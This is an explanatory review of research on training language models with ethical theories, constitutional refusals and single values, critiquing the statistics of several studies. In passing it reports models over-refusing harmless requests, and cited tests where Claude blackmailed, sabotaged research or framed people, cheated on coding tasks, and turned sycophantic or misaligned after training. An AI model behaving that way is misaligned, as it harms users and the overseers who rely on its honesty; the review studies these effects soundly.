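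The students also fine-tuned the same model on 6,000 ordinary requests, such as how to cite a quotation in a research paper. Training on the model's own answers raised both alignment and coherence, so moral content is not necessary for an improvement. Training on answers from stronger models had little effect on alignment and lowered coherence. These models answered a different set of test questions, so it is unclear how much of the 4.8-point gain came from the bioethics.

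### Learning by resemblance

On the sceptical view, fine-tuned models judge a new case by its resemblance to training cases. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, argue that this limits how far moral training can generalise, because cases with the same moral basis may have little else in common. In one dataset, "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" are both labelled "authority". A model that relies on similar wording or subject matter has no obvious way to connect them.

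Liu and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to identify the moral foundation behind a situation. It did far better on its training examples than on new ones. They then simplified the task to two categories and increased the training set in stages from 1,000 examples to 210,000. Accuracy on new cases did not improve for one dataset and barely improved for the other. When the same model was trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, its accuracy on new reviews kept rising with more data.

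They also fine-tuned two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, to judge everyday situations. For each new situation, they compared the model's internal activations with those for a sample of training cases. In at least 97 per cent of test cases, the model was more likely to give the verdicts of training cases with similar activations than the verdicts of those with different activations. Having the model name the moral foundation before giving its verdict improved its answers and made it depend less on similar training cases. But the training cases that seemed to help most were generally no more likely to share the new case's moral foundation than they were without this step.

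This is a useful warning about MoralReason, where close matches between training and test dilemmas were likely, but it is a weaker argument against moral learning in general. A model that had really learned a principle would probably also represent cases covered by that principle in similar ways, so a link between similarity and verdicts does not rule out understanding. The labels are also debatable. Many people would call sending a child away from his own party unkind or unfair before they called it a breach of authority. Liu and colleagues reply that the task cannot be too difficult, since BERT reached almost perfect accuracy on some of its training data, but a model can memorise inconsistent labels without being able to predict new ones.

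Their models also learned from short everyday verdicts by supervised fine-tuning, without reasoning at length first. An and Du chose reinforcement learning with written reasoning because earlier research on other tasks had found that both improve generalisation. These methods may explain why their utilitarian model did well, but An and Du did not train a supervised model on the same dilemmas for comparison.

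### When a few words change the verdict

Any change in verdicts after training also has to be compared with how easily verdicts change without it. Sauter and Schirmer took 302 of the MoralChoice dilemmas and added small pieces of context while keeping the two actions the same. Some versions spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule. Others described the victims' suffering vividly or replaced strangers with family members. They gave the dilemmas to 22 models and asked about each version 60 times, varying the question form and the order of the options.

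Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Stating the benefit had the largest effect on average. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the same kinds of context also changed human verdicts, by 8 points for stated benefits, 11 for vivid suffering and 12 for family. The shifts are therefore not simply errors, since someone might have good reasons for treating a case differently when the victim is their child.

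A change of 5 or 10 points after fine-tuning may therefore be weak evidence of what the model has learned. If researchers give the original and fine-tuned models the same dilemmas, the wording alone cannot cause the difference, but the difference may still depend on the wording. Suppose a model breaks the rule in 30 per cent of plain dilemmas and 40 per cent of those that spell out the benefit, and utilitarian training changes these figures to 30 and 50 per cent. A test using only dilemmas that spell out the benefit would show a 10-point move towards utilitarianism, even though the rate for plain dilemmas had not changed. The model would have become more responsive to stated benefits without starting to look for unstated ones.

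Comparisons between different tests are riskier still. If a fine-tuned model scores 10 points more utilitarian on hospital cases than on theft cases, the theory may have failed to carry over to theft, or the hospital cases may describe more suffering.

A change in wording can also affect whether a model answers at all. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) re-examined a finding that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini was more utilitarian than GPT-4o on the trolley problem. GPT-4o scored low because it refused to answer when the question "Should I...?" asked for personal advice. When Himmelreich asked whether the act was morally permissible, all four models he tested gave mostly utilitarian answers. The results were less clear for the footbridge problem, where reasoning models tended to be more utilitarian across different wordings but often refused to answer or gave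 a non-utilitarian answer.

Moral fine-tuning can easily make a model more willing to answer, which can be mistaken for a change in its moral views. MoralReason's reward subtracts 3 points for an unclear choice, its largest penalty, so training pushed all its models strongly toward a clear choice. A model that used to avoid killing the wounded soldier by refusing to answer might now pick an option, and its utilitarian score could rise even if its view of killing had not changed. Researchers can check for this by counting refusals separately and by asking each question in several ways, before and after training. A change that appears in every version of the question is much better evidence of a new moral view than a larger change in only one.

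## What happens when safety refusals are taught through one ethical theory?

The experiments on dilemmas and games tested only for spillover to other choices and actions. In 2026, researchers looked for more distant spillover by teaching copies of one model to refuse harmful requests, giving each copy reasons from a different ethical theory. They then checked whether the copies also refused kinds of request missing from the training data, and whether the copies endorsed general statements of the theory behind their refusals.

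### How the training worked

The team started with Mistral-7B, a 2023 model with about seven billion weights. They fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions to make a helpful-only model, which follows instructions but has not learned to refuse harmful ones.

They also prepared four constitutions, each a list of ten principles. Under the consequentialist constitution, the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences, and everyone's welfare generally gets equal consideration. It also allows for rule-based versions of the theory and for agents who do enough good instead of the most possible. The deontological constitution forbids murder, torture, coercion and intentional harm to innocent people whatever the benefit, though it leaves room for exceptions in a catastrophe. The virtuous constitution, which draws on Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, tells the assistant to judge every instruction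 for itself and treats the assistant's own excellence in reasoning as its ultimate good. The subordinate constitution describes a social role more than a theory of right action. It comes from Aristotle's account of the "natural slave" in the *Politics* and tells the assistant to take its goals from humans, obey reasonable commands and regard its dependence on humans as good for it.

To check that the constitutions matched their sources, the team removed the names and had two other models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rate the match from 0 to 10. The consequentialist and deontological constitutions each scored 10 for their own theory and 0 or 1 for the other. The virtuous constitution scored between 7.5 and 8 for Aristotle's virtue ethics.

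The training data came from Constitutional AI, a process of critique and rewriting that Anthropic introduced in 2022. The helpful-only model answered a harmful request. A much larger model, Hermes 3, then criticised the answer using one constitution and rewrote it, repeating this for three rounds. The team paired the last version with the original request and used the pairs for supervised fine-tuning with LoRA. They chose Hermes 3 because it had little safety training, and more might have obscured the differences between the constitutions.

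Each model's data consisted of 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 rewritten answers to harmful requests, of which the team set aside a tenth for checking. The harmful requests for the broad models covered many subjects, including weapons, cybercrime, harassment and misinformation, while those for each narrow model came from a single category, either harassment or illegal activity. Four constitutions and three sets of requests made twelve models. The requests in each set were the same for every constitution, so only the answers differed.

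Categories of harm overlap, so the team also filtered the narrow data. They had Claude and Gemini search 700 harassment requests for anything about chemical or biological material, and removed two. They searched 700 requests about illegal activity for misinformation in a similar way and found nothing to remove. Chemical and biological material could then serve as an unfamiliar category for the harassment-only models, and misinformation for the illegal-only models. The team did not filter out the other categories.

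### Four reasons not to ruin a colleague

One request was for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation. The helpful-only model listed at least 35, including spreading rumours, making false accusations and sabotaging the person's work.

Under the consequentialist constitution, Hermes's critique was that these tactics would cause distress, poison the workplace and make people less productive. The rewritten answer was that the plan would do more harm than good and that integrity brings the best long-term results for everyone. Under the deontological constitution, the critique was that the tactics treat a colleague as a mere means, and the rewritten answer was that nobody may violate another person's dignity like this, whatever the circumstances. In the virtuous version, the critique was that the original assistant had obeyed mechanically, and the rewritten answer was a refusal because helping would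 go against the assistant's own honesty and integrity. The subordinate version described the plan as dishonest and bad for the team's stability, and suggested talking to a manager.

All four answers are refusals, and they give almost the same practical advice, which is to behave professionally and take any real complaint through the proper channels. Because the theories agree on what to do, the model can learn the difference between them only from the reasons. An and Du's MoralReason, by contrast, kept only dilemmas on which the theories did not all agree.

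The subordinate constitution suits this task badly because it tells the assistant to accept the user's guidance, and this user wants to hurt someone. Hermes avoided the conflict by criticizing the assistant for choosing on its own to help ruin a colleague, although the user had asked for that. The final answer contains nothing about obedience. If many of the 500 examples were like this one, the subordinate models had little chance to learn deference.

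### How far the refusals spread

The team gave every model 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, leaving out those about copyright, and sampled five answers to each. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled every answer harmful or safe. The helpful-only model gave harmful answers 92.1 per cent of the time. The figures after training, in per cent, were:

| Constitution | Broad training | Harassment only | Illegal activity only |
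|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 4.4 | 22.0 | 9.5 |
| Deontological | 6.3 | 22.8 | 10.2 |
| Consequentialist | 7.8 | 18.5 | 13.3 |
| Subordinate | 15.8 | 35.8 | 19.4 |

Even the worst model, the subordinate one trained only on harassment, gave harmful answers 56 percentage points less often than the original model. None of the twelve models' 95 per cent confidence intervals overlapped with the original's. The researchers call this emergent alignment, as the Harvard students did with their bioethics result. The evidence here is much stronger because the changes are larger and cover thousands of answers.

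These totals include requests of the kind each model had trained on. The categories that the team had filtered out are a harder test:

| Constitution | Chemical and biological requests, after harassment-only training | Misinformation requests, after illegal-only training |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 97.6 | 90.7 |
| Virtuous | 44.3 | 13.3 |
| Deontological | 36.7 | 15.2 |
| Consequentialist | 31.9 | 24.4 |
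| Subordinate | 44.3 | 28.9 |

A model trained to refuse only requests about bullying also became much less likely to help with dangerous chemicals. It still helped far more often than the broad models, which helped with between 7.6 and 13.8 per cent of these requests.

Refusal training seems to carry over better to requests that resemble the training data. The illegal-only models gave harmful answers to 4.8 to 14.3 per cent of the chemical and biological requests, and three of the four did better than the broad model with the same constitution. Making a banned substance is also a crime, so these requests were probably close to what the illegal-only models had seen. The category label is also loose, since one of the chemical and biological prompts asks where to buy party drugs.

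Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for harmful training in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how close test prompts were to the training data in a model's internal representations before fine-tuning. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Refusals may spread in the same gradual way, easily to neighbouring topics and only partly to distant ones.

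### Does the best theory depend on the training data?

The researchers argue that developers should judge an ethical theory partly by its projectability, meaning how well its lessons carry over to unfamiliar requests. The theory that produces the safest model when the training data cover everything might not do so when the data have gaps.

Their main evidence is that the ranking of the constitutions changed with the training data. After broad training, the virtuous model was the safest, and the consequentialist and deontological models were too close to separate statistically. After harassment-only training, the consequentialist model was the safest. On misinformation, these three models did about equally well after broad training, with rates between 3.0 and 5.2 per cent, but the consequentialist model did much worse than the other two after illegal-only training.

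The evidence that the overall ranking changes is weaker than this suggests. The ranking changed in only one of the two narrow training sets, since illegal-only training left the four constitutions in the same order as broad training. The change also depends on the mix of requests in HarmBench. Among the harassment-only models, the consequentialist one did better than the virtuous one on cybercrime (24.2 per cent harmful against 37.3) but worse on misinformation (18.9 against 9.3).

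The significance tests also overstate the evidence for differences between the models. The team counted the five answers to each request as independent results, giving 1,200 per model, but a model that helps with a request once will often help again. If the five answers were always alike, there would be only 240 independent results per model, and chance could easily produce the 3.5-point gap between the consequentialist and virtuous models. The team also trained only one model for each combination of constitution and data. Another training run on the same examples might shift the rates by a few points, and confidence intervals based on the test requests don't account for this. The subordinate model's last place is more certain, since it came last overall in all three conditions, usually by a wide margin.

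### The test of ethical outlook

All four constitutions recommend refusing, so the models might give fewer harmful answers because they became generic good assistants, without learning any particular ethics. To test this, the team used 360 statements from a 2022 collection of tests written with the help of language models: 100 on utilitarianism, 100 on deontology, 100 on virtue ethics and 60 on deference to authority. They asked each model whether it would say each statement. One utilitarian item, for example, is about trying to maximise the happiness of as many people as possible. About half the statements contradict the outlook being tested. A utilitarian should reject, for instance, a statement about always following moral rules even when this causes more harm.

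Claude Sonnet 4 sorted the answers into agreement with the outlook, disagreement and ambiguous replies. The percentages of agreement were:

| Model | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Virtue ethics | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61 | 63 | 93 | 57 |
| Consequentialist, broad | 82 | 13 | 72 | 43 |
| Consequentialist, harassment only | 84 | 32 | 76 | 38 |
| Consequentialist, illegal only | 75 | 56 | 86 | 45 |
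| Deontological, broad | 16 | 63 | 80 | 53 |
| Deontological, harassment only | 35 | 96 | 89 | 53 |
| Deontological, illegal only | 60 | 94 | 96 | 55 |
| Virtuous, broad | 59 | 69 | 90 | 45 |
| Virtuous, harassment only | 47 | 65 | 95 | 47 |
| Virtuous, illegal only | 69 | 60 | 91 | 53 |
| Subordinate, broad | 25 | 30 | 42 | 33 |
| Subordinate, harassment only | 60 | 79 | 89 | 68 |
| Subordinate, illegal only | 72 | 73 | 94 | 63 |

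Consequentialist training raised agreement with utilitarianism and lowered agreement with deontology in all three versions, although the fall from 63 to 56 per cent after illegal-only training is small enough to be chance. The researchers say deontological training had the exact opposite effect, but this is true only of the harassment-only model, whose agreement with deontology rose from 63 to 96 per cent while its agreement with utilitarianism fell from 61 to 35. The other two deontological models each showed half of this pattern. Illegal-only training raised agreement with deontology to 94 per cent but hardly changed agreement with utilitarianism. Broad training lowered agreement with utilitarianism to 16 per cent but left agreement with deontology at 63, although open disagreement with deontology fell from 26 to 12 per cent and ambiguous answers increased.

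Despite these gaps, the results are good evidence that a theory's content can spread beyond the requests used to teach it. The models had different constitutions but trained on the same requests, in the same way, with answers from the same rewriter. After training on harassment requests alone, one copy agreed with 84 per cent of the utilitarian items and another with 35 per cent, a difference that a shared habit of refusing cannot explain.

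### Why a high rank can mean nothing

The team first summarised the table with a score based on ranks. A model gets up to 4 points for how high its own outlook ranks among the four outlooks it was tested on, and up to 4 more for how high it ranks among the four models in agreement with that outlook. The broad virtuous and consequentialist models scored 8, the deontological model 6 and the subordinate model 4. For the narrow models, the team averaged the harassment-only and illegal-only results. The virtuous and deontological models scored 8, the consequentialist model 7 and the subordinate model 5.

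If every rank were random, the four scores would add up to 20 on average. The actual totals were 26 for the broad models and 28 for the narrow ones. The team calculated that chance would produce a total of at least 26 in 4.0 per cent of cases and at least 28 in 0.7 per cent. This calculation assumes the ranks are independent, but they are not, because only one model can come first on a given outlook.

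Ranks also ignore the size of a difference and where the model started. The narrow virtuous models earned full marks with an average of 93 per cent agreement with virtue ethics, against 92.5 for the deontological ones. And the untrained model had agreed with 93 per cent of the virtue items already, so a perfect score of 8 required no learning at all. The researchers recognised this problem and added a second measure, which they call constitutional voice:

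V = (change in agreement with the model's own outlook) − (average change in agreement with the other three).

The broad consequentialist model's agreement with utilitarianism rose by 21 points, while its agreement with the other outlooks fell by an average of 28, so its V is about 49. The broad virtuous model's V is −0.4. For the narrow models, the average V is 37.5 for deontological training, 33.9 for consequentialist training and less than 4 for the other two.

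Virtue ethics is a poor test case because agreement started at 93 per cent and had almost no room to rise. It started that high partly because hardly anyone would object to statements about developing honesty, courage and compassion. Items on which virtue ethicists disagree with other philosophers would be more informative. The virtuous constitution did have one visible effect that fits its content. It tells the assistant to judge instructions instead of obeying them, and agreement with deference fell from 57 per cent to between 45 and 53 per cent.

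V can be misleading because it can be positive even when agreement with the trained view falls. After broad subordinate training, the model's agreement with deference fell by 23 points, but its agreement with everything else fell further, so V was 16.7, which would suggest moderate success. The model had become evasive, giving ambiguous answers to about 62 per cent of the deference items and an even larger share of the utilitarian and deontological ones.

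The researchers conclude that this model became more deferential, as expected, because it openly disagreed with deference only 5 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent before training. This is not convincing, because the model disagreed even less often with the other three outlooks, at 0 to 2 per cent, so it had not become especially deferential. The narrow subordinate models are slightly better evidence. Their agreement with deference rose by about 12 and 7 points, but their agreement with deontology rose by more. One of their answers suggests a reason. The harassment-only subordinate model agreed with a statement about duties that hold regardless of consequences, and described its duties as those its users had assigned to it. The judge counted this as agreement with deontology, although Kant did not mean a duty to follow orders.

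### A theory, a character or a set of phrases?

The researchers conclude that narrow training can give a model a distinct ethical persona, which they connect to the persona selection model. Their results count against the view that every constitution produces the same good assistant, but a model could have learned to repeat a theory's language without applying the theory.

The training answers contain that language. In the co-worker example, the deontological refusal includes the claim that whether an act is right depends on moral norms and not on its results. This is close to a definition of deontology, and many of the test items are about the same idea. When the harassment-only deontological model answered those items, it wrote of people's "inviolable moral standing", a phrase from its constitution. The consequentialist model explained its agreement with maximising happiness "from a consequentialist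 perspective". The models were trained on the theory in 500 answers about harassment or crime, and then repeated it outside those topics. If the training answers had contained no reasons, the models would have had to infer a theory from the refusals alone. The result is still spillover, but the test items are more similar to the training answers than the difference in subject matter suggests.

The consequentialist and deontological models both agreed with a test statement about perfecting one's character through courage, humility, patience and wisdom, and each justified this from its own theory. The judge counted only the deontological answer as agreement with virtue ethics. If the judge often treated the two differently, part of the consequentialist models' apparent move away from virtue ethics comes from the scoring.

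Li and colleagues report that emergent misalignment differs fundamentally from a change of persona, and that no single direction in a model's activations accounts for it across differently trained models. Their evidence concerns harmful training, so it does not settle what happens when models learn refusals, but it makes the persona explanation less secure for emergent misalignment, where researchers first applied it.

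Cases like Transplant, in which a surgeon can kill one patient to save five, could help to separate these possibilities. If the consequentialist model had learned a utilitarian outlook, it should be more willing than the deontological model to allow the killing. If it had learned only to talk about outcomes, it might forbid the killing and cite outcomes as the reason. The team did not test any dilemmas in which the theories give different verdicts.

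### The missing control

None of the twelve models was trained on the same refusals with the ethical outlook removed. The constitutions act as controls for one another on the test of ethical outlook, but not on HarmBench, where the team compared the models only with each other and with a model that had never learned to refuse. The experiment therefore cannot show that ethical theory contributed to the fall in harmful answers.

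Plain refusals might have been enough to lower the rates of harm. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, fine-tuned similar small models on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 100 to 2,000 harmful ones with safe answers, mostly refusals. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers without a constitution. A few hundred of them made the models substantially safer with little loss of ability, but too many made the models refuse harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, such as how to kill weeds. Safety examples made up at most about 9 per cent of the data in that study, compared with half in the experiment with four constitutions. The four-constitution experiment did not test harmless requests that sound dangerous, so its low rates of harm may partly reflect excessive refusal.

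Refusals may also have spread for a reason unrelated to ethics. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* that different kinds of harmful answer partly depend on the same weights, so training against one kind could also reduce the others. However, their main experiments used models that, unlike the helpful-only Mistral, already had safety training.

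Good behaviour also spreads in larger models that are taught no ethical theory. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5 per cent of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning data with health conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. Compared with a model trained on standard data with the same amount of computation, the health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, significantly so on 14, and significantly worse on one. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6 to 40.0 per cent. These results make it unlikely that emergent alignment is limited to small, old models such as Mistral-7B or requires a theory such as deontology. Repairing a misaligned model can take even less data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*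 (2025), 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

It is less clear whether giving reasons for a refusal improves on the refusal alone. The best evidence that it might comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The model misbehaved 22 per cent of the time. Training on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well reduced this to 15 per cent. When the team also prompted for training answers that discussed the assistant's ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A different dataset, in which the user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice, worked as well with a small fraction of the text. Its success depended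 on having Claude rewrite the advice to fit Anthropic's constitution as a last step, which lowered the rate from 19 per cent to about 1 per cent.

This supports the idea that a model learns more from reasons than from good conduct alone, but the rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways too. Anthropic's constitution also doesn't state a single ethical theory, and the tests measured what Claude did as an agent, not what it refused to write. Research on refusals suggests otherwise. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) reports that models trained to reflect on a request were about as safe as models trained on ordinary refusals but turned down fewer harmless requests, so in this study reasons made refusals more accurate without making them spread further.

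The experiment with four constitutions could easily add a control. Hermes could rewrite the same answers under a plain instruction not to help with harm, and the team could train a thirteenth model on them. If that model were as safe as the others, the theories would be unnecessary for safety. Its answers to the 360 statements could also help show whether learning to refuse regardless of what the user wants is enough to push a model towards rules and duties. The benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) is a good template for such comparisons because it pairs each harmful training set with a matched harmless one and reports coherence and refusals as well as misalignment. Coherence matters here because Claude was to label an answer safe whenever it gave no real help, so a garbled answer would count as safe.

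The experiment also doesn't show which other values changed. The utilitarian items produce a single score, which doesn't separate impartial beneficence from instrumental harm. The experiment included no questions about loyalty, purity, or politics.

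## Does training one value move the others?

Some researchers have changed one of a model's values at a time, such as security or honesty, and then checked whether the others changed. Their experiments can show whether a model's values are linked, as the association and persona routes predict. None of them trained a model on an ethical theory, so the experiments can't show whether a model extends a principle to new cases. The results still matter for ethical theories, because each theory gives some values priority over others. If a model can't learn to give more weight to security without also giving more weight to obedience, teaching it a whole theory will probably change some values unintentionally.

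### Measuring side effects

*Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) proposed a way to measure these side effects. Chen and Shen generated 264 everyday scenes, two for each combination of 12 countries and 11 topics such as work, religion and health. For each scene and each of 56 specific values, such as politeness and wealth, a model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it, for a total of 29,568 items. The 56 values belong to the ten Schwartz values. In a scene set in an American kitchen, pouring plenty of syrup over the pancakes expresses hedonism, while cooking for the children and going without coffee goes against it.

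The model under test rates each action from 1 to 5. Chen and Shen convert the rating to a number between −1 and +1 and reverse its sign if the action goes against the value. The average is the model's score for that value. If the researchers want to change value v, the gain is v's score afterwards minus its score before, and the side effect on another value w is

side effect on w = (average change in w) / |gain in v|.

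Suppose training raises security from 0.20 to 0.40, while conformity rises from 0.30 to 0.35 and stimulation falls from 0.10 to 0. The side effect on each other value is its change divided by the gain in security, which gives 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25 for conformity and −0.10 / 0.20 = −0.5 for stimulation. Stimulation therefore falls by half a point for each point that security gains. Dividing by the gain makes strong and weak training comparable, but the ratio becomes unreliable when the gain is tiny. If security had risen by only 0.01, a random drift of 0.02 in another value would count as a side effect of 2.

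This ratio comes close to answering the question of whether one value moves the others, but none of the paper's tables of results include it. They give the gain and a second measure, which concerns whether values move together from scene to scene. For each pair of values, Chen and Shen compute a rank correlation R between the changes in one and the changes in the other. It is near 1 if the scenes where security rose most are also the scenes where conformity rose most, near −1 if they are the scenes where conformity fell most, and near 0 if there is no pattern. They combine the correlations into a score for each value u and a score for the whole system:

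VAT(u) = √(sum of R² over all values paired with u)

nVAT = √(sum of R² over all pairs) / √10.

Chen and Shen call these scores a tax because they think any coordinated change makes training less precise. But coordination and spillover can occur separately. If security training raised conformity by exactly 0.3 in every scene, that large change wouldn't show up in the correlation, because it wouldn't vary between scenes. Two values can also rise and fall together across scenes while neither changes on average.

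### What a score of 0.12 means

Chen and Shen tested DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-4B. They steered all four by putting two, four or eight example decisions in the prompt, but fine-tuned only Qwen, so most of their evidence concerns moral conditioning rather than fine-tuning. In the main experiments they tried to strengthen security and to weaken power, hedonism and stimulation. They conclude that two interventions with similar gains can have quite different unwanted effects, and that coordinated changes centre on a few values, most often conformity, tradition and security.

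The system-wide scores behind these conclusions range from 0.09 to 0.15 for prompting, but the printed formula cannot produce a score below 1. Each of the ten values has a correlation of 1 with itself, so the sum is at least 10 and the score is at least √10 / √10 = 1.

The paper's heat maps leave out each value's correlation with itself, and the calculation probably did too, leaving 90 correlations. If their typical size is r, the printed formula gives √(90r²) / √10 = 3r, so a score of 0.12 would mean a typical correlation of 0.04. However, a figure in the published version of Chen and Shen's paper shows scores for individual values of about 0.25 to 0.55 in a GPT model. The printed formula makes the system-wide score a kind of average of these, so it should fall in the same range, but the table gives 0.12 to 0.14 for GPT with the same number of examples. Dividing by 10 instead of √10 removes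 the conflict, since ten individual scores of 0.4 then give √(10 × 0.4²) / 10, or about 0.13. If Chen and Shen divided by 10, a score of 0.12 means a typical correlation of about 0.13.

That is a weak link, with changes in one value accounting for less than 2 per cent of the variation in another, and it is close to what chance would produce. The test set has about 80 scenes, and two unrelated lists of 80 numbers typically have a correlation of about 0.11, positive or negative. Ten unrelated values would therefore get a system-wide score of about 0.11. Chen and Shen found that the score was stable when they recomputed it on random subsets of the scenes, but accidental correlations in the full set would mostly persist in the subsets. A better check would be to shuffle the scenes separately for each value and see how far the score drops. GPT-4o-mini's scores, at 0.12 to 0.15, are consistently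 above the chance level, but DeepSeek's and Qwen's, at 0.09 to 0.12, are not.

The claim that the pattern matches human values is also shaky. Chen and Shen cite security, conformity and tradition, which are neighbours on Schwartz's circle, as a sign that the model's values have a human structure. But they also report that strong links often join distant values, which fits the circle only if those values move in opposite directions. They could test the fit by plotting each correlation against the distance between the two values on the circle.

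Their account of training doesn't match their own results for power, the value they discuss in most detail. They report that supervised fine-tuning produces higher gains with a modest loss of coordination, and that DPO produces comparable or higher gains with a larger loss. But in their table, supervised fine-tuning has an average gain of −0.011 on power across six saved versions of the model, against 0.093 for DPO. The modest loss of coordination means little here, because supervised fine-tuning hardly changed power. It did better than DPO on stimulation (0.253 against 0.081) and slightly worse on hedonism. Both methods moved security in the wrong direction.

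One of Chen and Shen's examples is easier to interpret than their scores. In a scene at a crowded health fair, a model offered to guide families to the right services and watch their children. When prompted to suppress the value of power, it chose to wait quietly and let the families manage. The prompt was meant to reduce the wish for authority, but the model also stopped helping. Chen and Shen picked their examples for the size of the change, so this one shows a possible side effect but not how common it is.

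### Honesty, creativity and other traits

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, studied how often models express other values after being trained to express one. Their fifteen values are traits noticeable in a text, including empathy, honesty, creativity, privacy, humour, deception and violence. They started with four public collections of paired answers. A Mistral model listed the values in each answer, and the team kept the pairs in which only one answer expressed the target value. That answer became the preferred one, even if the original raters had rejected it. The number of pairs ranged from 637 for violence to 66,509 for empathy.

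They used DPO to train eight models with 8 to 13 billion weights. Three were base models, which had only learned to predict text, and five had also been trained to follow instructions. Each trained model then responded to 6,360 prompts about 212 political issues, such as fascism and the regulation of cryptocurrency. The prompts asked for essays, raps and other writing with a positive, negative or neutral slant. The same Mistral model listed the values in the responses.

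In the five instruction-following models, training alone raised the average share of responses expressing the target value only from about 3 per cent to about 4 per cent. An instruction in the prompt to express the value raised it to between 16 and 54 per cent, and combining the instruction with training raised it to between 22 and 56 per cent. The instruction had no effect on the base models until they were trained. Arora and colleagues used the combination for their main results on other values, safety and style because it worked best. In the instruction-following models, these results are mostly due to the prompt.

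Several related values appeared together. Models steered towards creativity often expressed innovation, those steered towards justice expressed fairness, and those steered towards honesty expressed respect and transparency. Some of this overlap is due to labelling, since one reader could call a passage creative and another could call it innovative. The labels were also uncertain. When people checked samples of the training answers, they found the target value in 77 per cent on average, but they found empathy in only 38 per cent of the answers meant to express it.

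Contrasting values appeared too. When Arora and colleagues steered the instruction-following models towards deception, the five most common values in the responses were transparency, accountability, understanding, respect and justice. Steering towards violence produced respect, understanding and inclusivity. The researchers think that earlier safety training overrode the new value. But the ranking doesn't show how much each value rose, so transparency may simply be a frequent theme when these models write about politics. In base models, which had no safety training, deception did become the most common value, though violence did not.

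The team tested safety by giving the models harmful instructions from the AdvBench collection. Compared with the original models, those steered towards empathy, honesty, legality or privacy refused more often, and those steered towards violence or deception refused less often. Steering towards creativity lowered refusals the most, even though creativity is not harmful in itself. One possible reason is that the creativity pairs rewarded inventive answers to requests, which is the opposite of refusing. The prompt could equally be the cause, since a model told to be creative may find a way to fulfil a request that it would otherwise refuse.

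On a test of 14 human-like behaviours, training on each of the fifteen values made the models use more empathetic language and validate users more, on average across the eight models. Mistral's open-minded version expressed the most empathy and emotion, and its humorous version sometimes claimed to have a physical body. Arora and colleagues conclude that value training makes models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter users or agree with them, but they did not test this directly. Telling someone that their frustration makes sense is different from agreeing with a false belief, although they cite earlier research in which training models to be warm increased sycophancy.

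Even the legality and violence values made the models more validating. When fifteen different values have the same effect, the most likely cause is something they share, such as the conversational style of the paired answers or the instruction to express a value. The team compared the steered models only with the originals. Comparing them with a model trained on random pairs from the same collections, with a neutral instruction in its prompt, would show how much of the change was due to the values.

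### Holding the other values still

In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tried to change one value in a model without changing the others. They wrote 594 statements expressing the ten Schwartz values, such as one about always being eager to set high standards (achievement). They combined these with different wordings of the question to make 16,000 survey items, each asking for a rating from 1 to 6. They first recorded each model's own ratings. To weaken a value, they changed the answers to all of its items in the training data to 1 and kept the model's original ratings for the other nine values. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each value.

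On statements held back from training, Qwen3 8B's ratings for self-direction fell by 2.96 points, while its ratings for the other values moved by an average of 0.28 points up or down. The averages for all ten values were:

| Model | Fall in the target value | Movement in other values | Movement per point of fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 2.56 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.39 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
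| Falcon3 7B | 2.26 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

The last column resembles Chen and Shen's ratio but ignores the direction of each change. Other values moved most, by 0.89 points, when the team weakened security in Llama. The team was least successful at weakening hedonism, which has the fewest test items. Its ratings fell by only 0.30 points in Qwen and not at all in Falcon.

An average over nine values can hide a large change in one of them. Stimulation is next to self-direction on Schwartz's circle, so a side effect would be most likely there, but it makes up only 162 of the roughly 2,500 non-target ratings. If stimulation had fallen by two points and nothing else had moved, the average movement would have been 0.13. Separate figures for each value would show whether the remaining movement was random or concentrated in the values next to self-direction.

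Even so, the result is good evidence that large spillover between values can be avoided. It doesn't show that spillover would be small if the training data left out the other values, because the data covered all ten and trained the model to keep nine of them where they were. To test that, the team would have to train another copy on the self-direction items only. In the nearest parallel, the experiment on bad medical advice, adding good advice on other subjects did not keep the bad behaviour narrow. The change may have been easier to keep narrow in the survey because each statement expresses one value fairly plainly, so it is usually clear which rule applies.

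### From ratings to judgments

A model that rates a value lower on a survey may have changed only in how it answers surveys. Nie and colleagues therefore gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, someone who recently got out of debt refuses to lend a struggling friend a large sum. GPT-4o labelled each post with the main value at stake, here security, and the verdict that a person who cared more about that value would give. A model that gives security less weight should be more likely to blame the poster for refusing. Two people checked 290 of GPT-4o's labels and found most of them reasonable.

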